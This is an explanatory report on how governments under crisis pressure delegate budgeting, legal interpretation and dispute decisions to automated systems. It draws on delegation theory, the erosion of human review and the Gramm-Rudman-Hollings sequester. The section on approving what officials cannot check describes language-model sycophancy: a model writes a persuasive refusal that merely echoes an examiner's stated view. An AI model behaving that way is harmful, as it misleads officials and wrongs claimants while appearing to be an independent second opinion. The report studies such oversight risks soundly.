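# How Governments Under Crisis Pressure Delegate Decisions to Automated Systems

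## What is delegated, and what counts as a crisis

Public agencies have let software make or shape decisions about people and money for decades. Roehl (2023) recounts in *Automated decision-making and good administration* that researchers described fully automated handling of minor traffic offences and student grants in the Netherlands as early as 2002. Since about 2024, agencies have also begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, for work that used to require a person to read a file. Governments often take such steps when they are short of time, money or staff. It is still unclear whether crises cause the change, why it tends to advance in small steps, and how hard it is to undo. These questions are harder to answer because "automated" and "crisis" can each mean several different things.

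An automated system is software that produces a decision, a draft decision or a ranking that officials use to make a decision. In this report, delegation means giving an automated system a task whose result settles or largely settles a public decision. An agency can therefore delegate a decision even if an official still signs it.

In an invented example, Irene Walsh cooks in a hotel. After a storm, the hotel cuts her week from 38 hours to 15, so she leaves and applies for unemployment benefit. The law where she lives refuses benefit to anyone who leaves a job without good cause. The hotel writes that the cut was temporary and that she knew it. Walsh says her manager told her the hours were gone for good, and a text message to that effect is on page 41 of the 60-page file.

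### Three kinds of software

Fixed-rule software follows if-then instructions that people wrote. It takes Walsh's wages for the past year, applies the formula in the statute and returns a weekly payment. The same inputs always give the same output, and someone with access to the code can trace how. But a mistake in the rule recurs in every case that meets its conditions. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) wrote for officials who commission new laws, lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the dangers.

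A statistical model finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions. After training on thousands of old claims, it might give Walsh's claim a 30% chance of ending in an overpayment. It compares her with earlier claimants who resemble her in the data, without applying the rule about good cause. Even specialists find the more complex models hard to explain.

Language models are also statistical models, but they are trained on text and produce new text. One could read all 60 pages, summarise them and write Walsh a refusal with reasons. Those reasons would read like an official's whether or not they were based on the file. This ability made it possible to automate the handling of contested letters and legal argument, whereas older software mostly needed facts that someone had already entered into form fields.

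*Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gives much the same history and adds that some people would not count rule-based systems as artificial intelligence. Studies of delegation should probably ignore that distinction, because Australia's Robodebt scheme raised wrongful welfare debts on a large scale using simple income averaging. A committee report in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* also places a statutory payment formula and machine learning on one spectrum.

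Roehl interviewed 43 insiders in Danish public administration and found that most of the benefits and risks they described depended much more on how far an agency had automated a decision than on which technique it used. The journal received the article in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the finding may not carry over to language models.

### Budgets, rules and disputes

Governments delegate many kinds of decision, but the ones that matter most in a crisis are budgeting (who gets public money and what is cut), legal interpretation (what a rule requires) and dispute resolution (who is right in a contested case).

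Walsh's claim involves all of them. Someone has to interpret the law to decide whether a cut from 38 hours to 15 gives a worker "good cause" to leave, and someone has to choose between her account and the hotel's. The weekly payment is also public spending, so if the benefit fund runs low, the ranking of claims determines who gets money this month and who waits. A single benefit system can do all of this even if its owners never describe it as a budgeting tool or a judge.

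The type of software affects how the legal question is answered. A programmer who writes "a cut of more than half counts as good cause" has interpreted the statute for every later claimant, possibly without consulting a lawyer. A statistical model reproduces what past examiners tended to do, without addressing the legal question. A language model generates a new interpretation of the phrase each time it runs, so two runs on the same file can give different results.

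Budgeting is also hard to describe in the usual legal terms. Roehl defines administrative decisions as legally binding decisions about what is lawful in a specific case for a specific person or firm. Walsh's refusal fits this definition, but a formula that divides disaster money among counties, or a list of grant programmes to close, is not addressed to any one person or firm. The people who lose out may have no letter to appeal against.

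### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, while effective authority is actual influence over what is decided, whoever signs. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which calls effective authority "real authority", gave an influential account of how the two can be held by different parties.

In their model a principal has the right to decide, and an agent investigates and recommends. She learns the facts for herself with probability E, and he learns them with probability e. If she knows the facts, she picks the option she likes best, worth B to her. If only he knows them, she accepts his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their aims match. Her expected payoff is

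E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is what it costs her to find out. The agent has effective authority whenever he knows the facts and she does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e. She could overrule him at any time. Since she has nothing better to put in place of his proposal, she does not.

The formula implies that additional human review is worth less as the system's recommendations improve. Human review here means a check by an official who can change or reject the output before it takes effect. A little more checking is worth (1 − αe)·B to the principal, which is half of B when αe is 0.5 and a twentieth of B when αe is 0.95. An official who reviews less as the system improves may therefore be acting sensibly.

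The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model has a career and private interests. A program has neither, but the people who specify it, sell it or count on its savings do have interests, and those can shape what it recommends. A more serious difficulty in applying the model to software is that accepting an unchecked proposal makes sense only if such proposals are, on average, better than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole assume they are, but an agency installing a new system in a hurry may not know whether this is true of its system.

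Effective authority is also hard to measure. One measure Aghion and Tirole suggest is how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but that count is ambiguous in a benefits office. If examiners change 2% of a system's drafts, the system may be right 98% of the time, or the examiners may not be reading the drafts. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a paper about research teams, treats approval as substantive only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. The same test works for a public office.

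When an agency buys a language model from a vendor, some influence over the model may lie outside the agency. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, separates three levels of control: the vendor trains the model towards certain values, the organisation writes the instructions, and the user asks the question. The organisation cannot undo the vendor's training. Suppose a ministry tells its system to give claimants the benefit of the doubt after the storm. If the model would otherwise refuse with probability 0.90, lowering that to 0.50 takes a shift of about 0.51 on Park's scale of distance between probability distributions. From 0.99, the shift is about 1.61, more than three times as large.

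Park tested the idea on 20 two-option scenarios. After the vendor's value training, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) became much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid, but the evidence about the cause is indirect because their developers do not release the versions from before this training. The scenarios concerned business management, so they do not show how often the problem would occur with benefit claims. They do suggest that an agency can have formal authority over a decision and still be unable to get its own tool to change its recommendation.

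### Five degrees of delegation

Roehl describes a continuum from systems that collect and present data, through systems that suggest a decision, to systems that decide with no official involved. Systems of the last kind differ considerably in what can happen after the decision, so it helps to split that category and follow Walsh's claim through five degrees.

At the lowest degree, retrieval, the system finds Walsh's pay records, the relevant section of the law and some earlier rulings, and an examiner decides. The examiner has most of the effective authority, but only over the case as the system presents it. If the system leaves out page 41, she will weigh the hotel's letter against Walsh's word alone and may well refuse. Whoever selects the evidence can shape a decision without any right to approve it, a point that *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* makes about research.

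With drafting, the system recommends a refusal and writes the letter, which the examiner then signs or changes. Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals, in which a language model drafts and a human referee reviews, is an example. Who has effective authority depends on how much time the examiner has. In an hour, she can read the file, find the text message and reach her own view, but in seven minutes she can check little more than the name on the letter, so the system in practice makes the decision. Park uses the term "delegated judgement" for the point at which recommendations arrive so regularly, and with such plausible reasons, that decision support begins to work this way.

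A default decision takes effect unless an official objects. Walsh's refusal goes into a queue and is sent on the fifth day unless someone stops it. The examiner has the same legal power as before, but her silence now counts as agreement. The system has effective authority over every claim that no one opens, and the examiner has effective authority over the rest. Whoever decides which claims get a warning flag also has some of this authority.

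When a decision can be appealed, the system sends it out at once, and a person checks it afterwards only if Walsh asks. The system has effective authority over everyone who does not appeal, and the tribunal has authority over those who do. This arrangement also shifts work to Walsh, who must understand the letter, meet the deadline and produce the text message in a month when she has no wages.

At the highest degree of delegation, the system's decision is final, and no official or tribunal reviews a refusal before or after it is made. Effective authority belongs to the system and to the people who wrote its rules or chose its training data, none of whom has heard of Irene Walsh. Few legal systems would allow this openly, since courts usually keep some power of review. But something close to it can arise in practice, for instance when a lawyer would cost more than the sum at stake or the money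 has already gone to someone else.

Default and appealable decisions resemble what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can reverse the decision later, but she will do so only if leaving it in place would hurt her more than reversing it. Reopening Walsh's file takes an examiner's time, while a wrongful refusal saves the agency money, at least at first. A benefits agency that counted only its own losses would therefore correct too few refusals. A right of appeal helps because it lets the person who bears the loss start the review.

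Some legal systems distinguish automated systems that help an official decide from those that make the decision. In Australia, OPC tells officials that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes an administrative decision itself. Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* lists one provision that gives this authority, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, under which the head of the department "may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* covers 23 agencies with statutory authority of this kind. Systems that only retrieve information or draft text seem not to need such authority, since an official still formally makes the decision. The same goes for the system used by the seven-minute examiner, even though it settles her cases about as firmly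 as an appealable decision would.

### What counts as a crisis

For an agency, a crisis is a period in which it has too little time, too little money or too many cases to decide in its usual way. Each of these reduces the time an official can spend on a case. If an office has 100 examiners with 420 minutes a day each for claims, and 600 claims fall due each day, every claim gets 70 minutes. A surge to 6,000 claims a day reduces that to seven minutes. At 600 claims a day, a budget cut that removes a quarter of the examiners reduces it to about 52. With all 100 examiners, the office can spend 70 minutes on each claim in a backlog of 12,000 if it has 20 working days to clear them, but only about 17 if ministers want it done in five.

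In Aghion and Tirole's model, having fewer minutes to review a proposal lowers E, and they name overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's effective authority. Their principal gives an urgent proposal only a cursory look, or none if she trusts the agent enough. If an office already uses a drafting tool, effective authority could therefore pass to the tool in the week that claims surge, even if the office buys nothing new and changes no rules.

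Pandemics, recessions and climate disasters combine the pressures differently. A pandemic brings too many cases and too little time, because lockdowns put people out of work within weeks while the agency's staff are ill or at home. Money may be plentiful for a while if the government borrows to pay for relief. In a recession, claims rise more slowly, but tax revenue falls at the same time, so the agency has too many cases and too little money. After a flood or fire, time is usually shortest because people need shelter that night, and the papers that would prove their claims may be lost. Money tends to run short later, during rebuilding.

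Instead of delegating decisions to an automated system, an agency in a crisis can hire temporary staff, let the queue grow, simplify the rules, or pay first and check afterwards. An agency's use of automation during a crisis is therefore weak evidence that it had no other choice. The OECD says that during COVID-19 governments, "faced with no alternative", packed years of technological change into weeks and months. But that statement is about digital tools in general, and some digital tools, such as online application forms, do not delegate decisions.

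The same OECD chapter gives ongoing fiscal pressure as a reason governments find artificial intelligence attractive, which is a different sort of cause from a virus. An external shock starts outside the agency on an identifiable date and eventually passes. Lasting scarcity is a shortage of staff or money that continues for years, often because of the government's own budgets. A declared emergency is a legal status that a government announces, and it may activate special powers or suspend ordinary rules on purchasing and consultation.

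An external shock, lasting scarcity and a declared emergency can coincide, as they did in many countries in 2020, but they support different conclusions. With an external shock, a researcher can compare the same agency before and after, or compare it with one that the shock missed. Lasting scarcity has no clear start date for a before-and-after comparison. A government that cuts staff and buys software in the same year may have wanted both from the start, in which case the shortage did not cause the purchase. Robodebt began as a budget savings measure, not as a response to a disaster. A declaration raises a further problem because the government that declares the emergency may want the powers it brings, and can keep the declaration in force after the shock has passed.

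## Theories of why crises lead to delegation and why it advances in steps

The argument that crises push governments into lasting delegation has four premises. A crisis makes speed more valuable and opposition weaker. After an agency installs a system, the system's role keeps growing even though nobody formally decides that it should. Officials keep approving output they cannot check. And a state that needs fewer people to run it has less reason to listen to them. Most of the theory behind the first two premises comes from scholars who wrote about legislatures and welfare programmes before language models existed, so it may not apply to software.

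### Speed, opportunity and blame

Wrong decisions and late decisions both cost a claimant like Irene Walsh money. Suppose a wrong refusal does $3,000 of harm and each day of waiting does $5. Examiners take 20 days to reach a claim. A tool decides the same day but wrongly refuses four more claimants in every hundred. Its extra mistakes cost 0.04 × $3,000 = $120 per claim on average, while the waiting it avoids is worth only $100, so the agency should keep the examiners. After the storm, the queue grows to 60 days. Avoiding the wait is now worth $300, so the tool is the better choice, although its error rate hasn't changed. If an advance payment to everyone in the queue cut the harm of each day's wait to $1, the examiners would be the better choice even with the long queue.

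Transaction-cost theories of delegation generalise this comparison. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) likens a legislature to a firm choosing whether to make a part or buy it. The legislature writes detailed policy itself unless doing so would be a greater burden than losing some control to an agency. A surge in cases makes it harder to decide them in the usual way, without making the loss of control any less serious.

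The comparison doesn't explain why an agency picks software over, say, temporary staff. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) suggests one reason. In his account, problems, proposals and political moods develop separately, and a policy window opens when they briefly come together. People who already have a proposal then attach it to the current problem. On this view, a crisis largely determines when an agency buys a system, but someone had already designed it, perhaps for a different problem.

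Officials also want to avoid blame. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes ways to avoid it, including passing responsibility to another body and replacing judgement with a fixed procedure. An automated system can do both when there are cuts to make, because the minister can hold the agency responsible and the agency can say it applied the same rule to everyone. This protection may not last. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a simple formula, but the government still faced a Royal Commission.

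The factors above do not explain why delegation would outlast the crisis. For that, the argument relies on the ratchet effect, the claim that powers and tools adopted in a crisis shrink afterwards, but not to their pre-crisis level. The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case for it in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which traces the growth of the US federal government through two world wars and the Depression. He attributed much of the effect to a change in ideas, as people who have lived under emergency powers come to regard them as normal.

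If automation stays above its pre-crisis level, that alone does not show a ratchet, because it might have risen as far without the crisis. Suppose software settles 10% of an agency's decisions before a pandemic, 60% at its height and 35% three years later. If agencies that the pandemic barely touched also went from 10% to 35% over the same years, the pandemic only brought forward a 25-point rise that was coming anyway.

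One historical case seems to show both the crisis and the ratchet. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how the Tang court in China needed to get military orders to regional commanders quickly after the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century. The regular civil service was thorough but slow, so the emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time, the eunuchs gained the authority to move some reports up the queue and hold others back. A famine report that reached the emperor after he had approved a campaign would have come too late to affect that decision. The emperor kept his formal authority, but much of the effective authority had passed to the eunuchs who controlled what he read.

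Niu uses the case to illustrate a mechanism, so it cannot show how often emergency shortcuts grow in this way. The history he quotes on the eunuchs' power was also written by a scholar-official, and scholar-officials were the eunuchs' rivals.

Government offices rarely move as fast as the first premise seems to require. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative economic and social effects to take decades. In slides based on that work, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the slower process of people adopting those products and adapting to them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite a field evaluation that shows how slow this last stage can be. Software identified fraudulent firms for a tax department, and inspections confirmed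 that the firms did not exist. Yet the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. An agency that buys a system hurriedly during a crisis may therefore leave it mostly unused.

This is a good reason to doubt that a crisis can transform an agency within months. It is a weaker objection to the claim that delegation advances in small steps, because slow change is already part of that claim. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that effects can arrive gradually and still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies. Drafting tools may also spread faster than fraud detectors, because an office that sends letters already has a procedure for handling a drafted letter.

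### Change without a formal decision

A government can pass a law to let software decide more cases, but laws take time and attract opponents. In *Drift and Conversion* (2015), Jacob Hacker, Paul Pierson and Kathleen Thelen describe two ways policies change while their formal rules stay the same. In drift, circumstances change and nobody updates the rules, so the policy's effects change. In conversion, people use existing rules or tools for a new purpose.

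A benefits agency could experience both drift and conversion. A legislature might require an examiner to approve every refusal at a time when examiners have 70 minutes for each claim. If a surge in claims cuts that to seven minutes, the rule's wording stays the same but it now guarantees little more than a signature, which is drift. Conversion occurs if the agency buys a system to find the most urgent claims and managers later use its scores to choose whom to investigate for fraud.

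Administrative law may be drifting in a similar way. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, observe that agencies increasingly use AI to generate, interpret and carry out policy, while the legal standards for delegation, reason-giving and judicial review still assume human officials. Their article is mainly conceptual and does not measure how much this mismatch matters in practice.

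Layering adds new rules or tools on top of old ones, which gradually changes how the whole system works. In Walsh's agency, the first layer might be a tool that drafts decisions for examiners to check. A year later, managers set a target of 40 decisions a day, which is reasonable only for an examiner who accepts most drafts. Then they drop the requirement for a supervisor's second signature on drafts that the examiner has not changed. Finally, to clear a backlog, they let unopened drafts go out after five days. The agency has moved from drafting to default decisions without anyone repealing the examiner's power to decide.

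In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Thelen argue that the form of change depends on how easily defenders of an arrangement can block its repeal and how much discretion its rules leave to the people who apply them. They expect layering when defenders are strong and rules are strict, drift when defenders are strong and rules are loose, and conversion when defenders are weak and rules are loose. A strict right to a hearing before a human referee, defended by unions and judges, would therefore probably remain in law while the agency built a faster automated track alongside it.

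These mechanisms can also work against automation. A court can rule that an old duty to give reasons also covers a new kind of software, which restricts the agency without any new law. A statistical model trained on old claims can become less accurate as the economy changes, until examiners stop trusting it. A tool that nobody formally renewed may have survived because it works well, so its persistence alone does not show that the agency has lost control of it.

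Opposition can also build up until a system is removed all at once. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which people lose so much trust in an automated welfare system that they demand its abolition, and compares this with the public reaction to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The scenario is a thought experiment about future systems, but if it is right, delegation might advance in small steps and retreat in a few large ones.

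### Approving what one cannot check

An agency might still stop this process if the officials who approve the system's output could notice when it went wrong. Niu argues that they often cannot, because of a verification gap between what officials approve and what they can check.

Niu's example is the Ming court. In 1380 the emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself, which left the throne with more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor approved the reply or wrote his own. Approving a draft took a stroke of the brush, while rejecting it meant going back over the case and writing a new answer. According to the official history that Niu quotes, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

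Language models may widen the gap because their errors are harder to spot than those of older software, which often failed in obvious ways. An examiner can find these errors only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to save. Niu also points to research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users' views, even incorrect ones. If an examiner types that Walsh's claim looks weak, the model may write a persuasive refusal. The examiner could take this as a second opinion when it largely repeats her own.

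Even an examiner who suspects an error may let it pass. Niu notes that an official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong bears full responsibility, whereas one who follows it into a mistake can point to its reliability. Suppose she believes with probability r that the draft is wrong, and that she would get only a fraction s of the usual blame for following a wrong draft. Overriding carries less expected blame when

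1 − r < s·r, that is, when r > 1/(1 + s).

If wrongly following the system and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, s is 1, and the examiner overrides whenever the draft is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly following it brings only a quarter as much blame, she overrides only when she is more than 80% sure the draft is wrong. She can therefore read the evidence correctly and still sign. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

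Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, raise a similar concern using principal-agent theory, to which Aghion and Tirole's model also belongs. Poor training data or a badly specified goal can make a system's output differ from what the agency wants, much as private interests would with a human agent's work. They describe a risk of "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage wider use, which then erodes control.

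Yet people constantly rely on things they cannot check, and are often right to. In Aghion and Tirole's model, it makes sense to review recommendations less as they get better. Niu himself calls the dependence rational, and he concedes that his cross-national data on recorded AI failures cannot show whether a low count reflects real safety or hidden mistakes. An agency can also take back a delegated task if the results are bad, though how easily depends largely on what has happened to its staff.

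### Forty referees and one tool

A hypothetical appeals agency employs 40 referees, who each need 60 minutes to decide a case. Working seven hours a day, they decide 280 cases, and the same number arrive. A tool that summarises files and drafts decisions then cuts the time per case to 15 minutes. Ten referees can now do the work of 40, and the agency, short of money, lets the other 30 go.

Two years later, an audit finds that the tool causes wrong decisions in 5% of cases, or 14 a day. The director has the legal right to switch it off immediately. But without the tool, ten referees can decide only 70 of the 280 cases that arrive each day. Switching it off would prevent the 14 wrong decisions but leave 210 more people a day without a decision, and after 20 working days 4,200 people would be waiting.

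She could hire the referees back. If that takes six months, or about 125 working days, the backlog will reach 26,250 cases, and a restored staff of 40 could only keep up with new cases, not reduce the backlog. There may also be few people left to hire. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and workers across the economy stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. The same could happen in a profession as small as benefit refereeing.

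A faster tool makes the problem worse because it lets the agency cut more staff. If software makes staff k times faster and the agency cuts them to 1/k of their former number, switching it off leaves 1/k of the old capacity. At six minutes a case, the agency would need only four referees, who could handle a tenth of the work without the software. Wuttke and colleagues call this danger dependency, meaning that delegation becomes harder to reverse as governments reduce their human capacity.

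However, the agency depends on the tool because it cut staff, and it could have cut fewer. With 20 referees and the tool, each case would get 30 minutes of review instead of 15, and switching the tool off would leave half the old capacity. Whether that is worth ten more salaries depends on how likely the tool is to fail. Even if it is worth it, an agency in a budget crisis may be unable to afford the extra referees.

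The agency can also check the tool without reading every file. Two additional referees could decide 14 randomly chosen cases a day from scratch, spending the full 60 minutes on each, for a total of 70 in a five-day week. If the tool causes errors in 5% of cases, the chance that all 70 are correct is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%, so the referees would probably find the problem in the first week. A week's sample would miss an error that affects one case in a thousand 93% of the time. The referees would also need the complete file, including whatever the tool left out. Niu proposes that systems record the documents they retrieved and then excluded. Sampling protects claimants as a group, but an individual who is wrongly refused still has to appeal unless her case is one of the 14.

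The staffing example also helps explain why delegation might advance in steps. Suppose a new crisis doubles arrivals to 560 cases a day. The ten remaining referees can spend seven and a half minutes on each case with the tool, compared with 30 if the agency had kept all 40. The agency can hire in a hurry, let the queue grow, or let some drafts go out without review, and only the last is both quick and cheap. The staff cuts after the first crisis have made further delegation look necessary in the second.

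### A state that needs fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single agencies to the state. They hold that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because the state could not function unless they paid taxes, staffed offices and served in the army. A government that wants taxable income has a reason to educate its population. A ruler who needs thousands of officials and soldiers to carry out orders has to consider that some may refuse.

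If AI systems came to generate most taxable income and do most administrative and security work, these reasons would weaken even if elections continued. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody needs to plan this. States would adopt the systems to keep up with rivals and save money. States might also find AI systems easier to control than civil servants, who can take bribes, form their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

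In a milder version of the outcome, people live well under an efficient government they can no longer influence. In a more extreme one, the state treats them as a nuisance, and they struggle to keep basic freedoms.

The closest parallel is the rentier state, which depends more on oil revenue or other external income than on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues write that such states become more independent of their populations, because untaxed citizens engage less in politics and the government can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026), a paper about weak states, independently draws on older research to argue similarly that rulers who raise money at home must bargain more with society, and have stronger incentives to build a competent administration, than rulers who live on external income.

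The parallel has limits, since Norway had a stable democracy before it found oil and kept it. Pensioners are also a difficulty for the theory. They do no military service and little paid work, yet many democratic governments treat them with great care, apparently because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have working relatives and live in states that still depend on human labour in general. The disagreement is over whether votes would be enough without that dependence, which no country has yet tested.

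Two papers build on the theory more than they test it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions which see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will "rationally optimize it away". The appeals agency's decision to cut 30 referees resembles this, but the paper gives little evidence for the causal chain it asserts. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens who no longer fund them. It relies heavily on the comparison with rentier states and overstates it, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to pay for extensive public services. Rentier states seem to offer better evidence that citizens lose influence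 than that they become poor.

Bullock and colleagues also warn that the state could lose its legitimacy and its ability to govern if companies, citizens and criminals adopt powerful AI faster than governments do. They draw on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor between a state that dominates society and an "absent Leviathan" too weak to protect anyone. A benefits office that takes a year to pay people after a flood has failed them, even if a conscientious official reads every page.

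They add that crude automation can be less fair than capable automation. The US tax authority audits many low-income workers who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for rule-based software to process. A more capable system might consider individual circumstances and also handle the complicated returns of the rich.

Bullock and colleagues' case for adoption depends on artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems that match or exceed the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They say that good governance in a world with such systems "would essentially demand widespread automation". They assume the systems would outdo officials on cost, scale and quality, so the conclusion almost follows from the definition. An agency choosing a product during an emergency does not know whether the product meets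 that standard. Bullock and colleagues also warn that automation could concentrate control in very few hands, a concern similar to that of Kulveit and colleagues.

The fourth premise applies in a more modest form to a single agency. The 30 referees who left knew how the rules worked in practice. Some might have objected to an unlawful instruction or testified to an inquiry. Voters and courts remain, but they have fewer people inside the agency to learn from.

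### Five predictions

Together, the premises yield five predictions about how agencies behave. These depend mostly on the first three premises, so someone who rejects the argument about the state can still accept all five predictions.

1. Adoption clusters in crises. Agencies under a shock should introduce more automated systems than similar agencies that the shock missed. Equal rates would count against this, as would a pattern in which adoption simply follows the release of better software. Language models make the comparison harder, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when the worst pressure of the pandemic had passed.

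2. Tools outlast the crisis. They should remain in use after caseloads and budgets return to normal. If agencies regularly retire emergency tools at that point, the prediction fails. Survival alone is weak support, since useful tools survive too. It would be more telling if agencies kept emergency tools that performed worse than the available alternatives.

3. Human review thins. Officials should spend less time on each case, or catch a smaller share of the system's errors, as the years pass. Steady review times would count against this, especially if officials also kept finding errors that auditors had planted in the files. A fall in the number of overrides would not settle the matter by itself.

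4. Scope widens. A system should spread to new kinds of case, or move to a higher degree of delegation, without new legislation. The opposing evidence would be systems that stay within their original purpose, or legislatures that debate and approve each extension.

5. Reversal comes from outside the agency. Courts, auditors, legislators, journalists or voters should force most cancellations. Agencies that end their own systems after their own evaluations would count against this. Such cases are easy to miss, because a court ruling leaves a public record and a quiet internal cancellation may leave none, so a count based on news reports will probably make the prediction look stronger than it is.

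## Earlier crises that handed budget decisions to formulas

Legislatures handed budget decisions to formulas long before language models, so the ratchet effect can be tested on completed cases. Many of these formulas contain a trigger, a measured threshold that releases money or starts a measure without a new decision. The best-documented example is the US Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its three Senate sponsors.

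### Cuts by formula

The act addressed persistent deficits rather than a sudden shock. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), the federal deficit grew from $128 billion in fiscal year 1982 to $212 billion in 1985, and the House and Senate took seven months to agree on a single year's budget plan. When the government then needed a higher debt limit, the Senate attached a schedule of declining deficit limits to the bill that would raise it. The limit was $171.9 billion for 1986, then $144 billion, $108 billion, $72 billion and $36 billion in the following years, and zero for 1991.

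The act left Congress and the president to decide how to meet these targets. If they failed, the president had to order automatic cuts across the government, known as a sequester. Phil Gramm, one of the three senators, later testified that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester". He wanted the threat of a sequester to force a compromise. Agencies install most of the other systems in this report because they intend to use them.

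Each August, the president's budget office (OMB) and its counterpart in Congress (CBO) separately estimated the coming year's deficit, and their estimates were averaged if they differed. In most years the act allowed the deficit to exceed its target by up to $10 billion. If the excess was larger, the government had to cut spending by the full excess, half from defence and half from everything else. Within each half, every unprotected programme lost the same percentage. Social Security, Medicaid and food stamps were among the exempt programmes, and Medicare could lose no more than 1% in 1986 and 2% in later years.

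Take an invented country that plans to spend 1,000 million crowns and expects a deficit of 100 million. Its target is 70 million and its margin is 10 million, so it has crossed the threshold of 80 million and must cut the full excess of 30 million. Defence, with a budget of 300 million, loses 15 million, or 5%. The other 700 million must also yield 15 million, but 400 million of that goes on exempt pensions. A further 100 million goes on a health programme that can lose only 2%, which saves 2 million. The last 200 million, for schools, parks and courts, has to supply the rest, so each of them loses

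(15 − 2) / 200 = 6.5%.

Without the protections, every civilian programme would have lost about 2.1%.

The calculation ignores earlier cuts to a programme. If the legislature had already cut the parks budget from 20 million to 18 million that year, parks would still lose another 6.5%, even if growth in other spending had caused the sequester. The Congressional Research Service describes this problem in the real act. It also reports the argument that supporters of exempt programmes had less reason to bargain, since a sequester would not cut those programmes.

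A small difference in a forecast could also determine whether the government had to make cuts. If the invented country's expected deficit rises from 80 million to 81 million, its required cuts go from zero to 11 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*, the estimated deficit for fiscal year 1989 was just $0.5 billion below the $146 billion threshold, so there was no sequester, although the actual deficit was about $17 billion above the target. The government could also lower a year's reported deficit by selling assets or delaying payments.

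The act did allow for recessions. If growth stayed below 1% for two consecutive quarters, or the economy was forecast to shrink for two, Congress could vote under fast-track rules to suspend the cuts. Suspension required that vote, so it remained a political decision.

### Who applied the formula

The act gave the final calculation to the Comptroller General, who heads the office that audits federal spending for Congress. He reviewed the two estimates and reported the necessary cuts programme by programme. The president formally issued the order, but it had to contain exactly those cuts, so the Comptroller General effectively set the amounts.

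Congressman Mike Synar, who had voted against the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, sued within hours of its signing. A federal employees' union also sued, because the act had suspended its members' cost-of-living increases. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them 7–2 in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986).

The act's defenders argued that the Comptroller General's duties were "essentially ministerial and mechanical", so he was not really exercising power. The Supreme Court disagreed, because he had to judge the facts that determined how the act applied and interpret the act to work out which calculations it required. The majority held that interpreting a law in order to carry it out is the essence of executing it. Because Congress could remove him for causes as broad as "inefficiency", it had kept control over someone who executed the laws, which the Constitution does not allow.

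The Supreme Court objected to the official who applied the formula, but it did not forbid Congress to set budgets by formula. A lower court had found that the act gave officials enough guidance for the delegation to be lawful, and the justices did not rule on that question. The Supreme Court's reasoning still undermines a common defence of automated systems, that they merely calculate, because someone had to interpret the law to write their rules.

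### Repair and replacement

Congress had foreseen a legal challenge, so the act included a fallback in which a joint committee would put the cuts to an ordinary vote. Ten days after the ruling, both houses voted to restore the 1986 sequester, and President Reagan signed the measure that month.

The automatic cuts were meant for years when Congress could not agree, so an ordinary vote was a poor long-term substitute. In 1987 Congress therefore gave the power to trigger the cuts to the director of OMB, who works for the president. This saved the mechanism but removed a safeguard that had probably helped the act pass. The lower court in Synar's case had found that the House wanted the Comptroller General involved because it thought OMB favoured the president, and had doubted that the act would have passed without him. Congress also postponed the balanced budget from 1991 to 1993 and raised the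 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion.

The government ordered three sequesters while the deficit targets were in force. The Congressional Research Service traces what happened to each.

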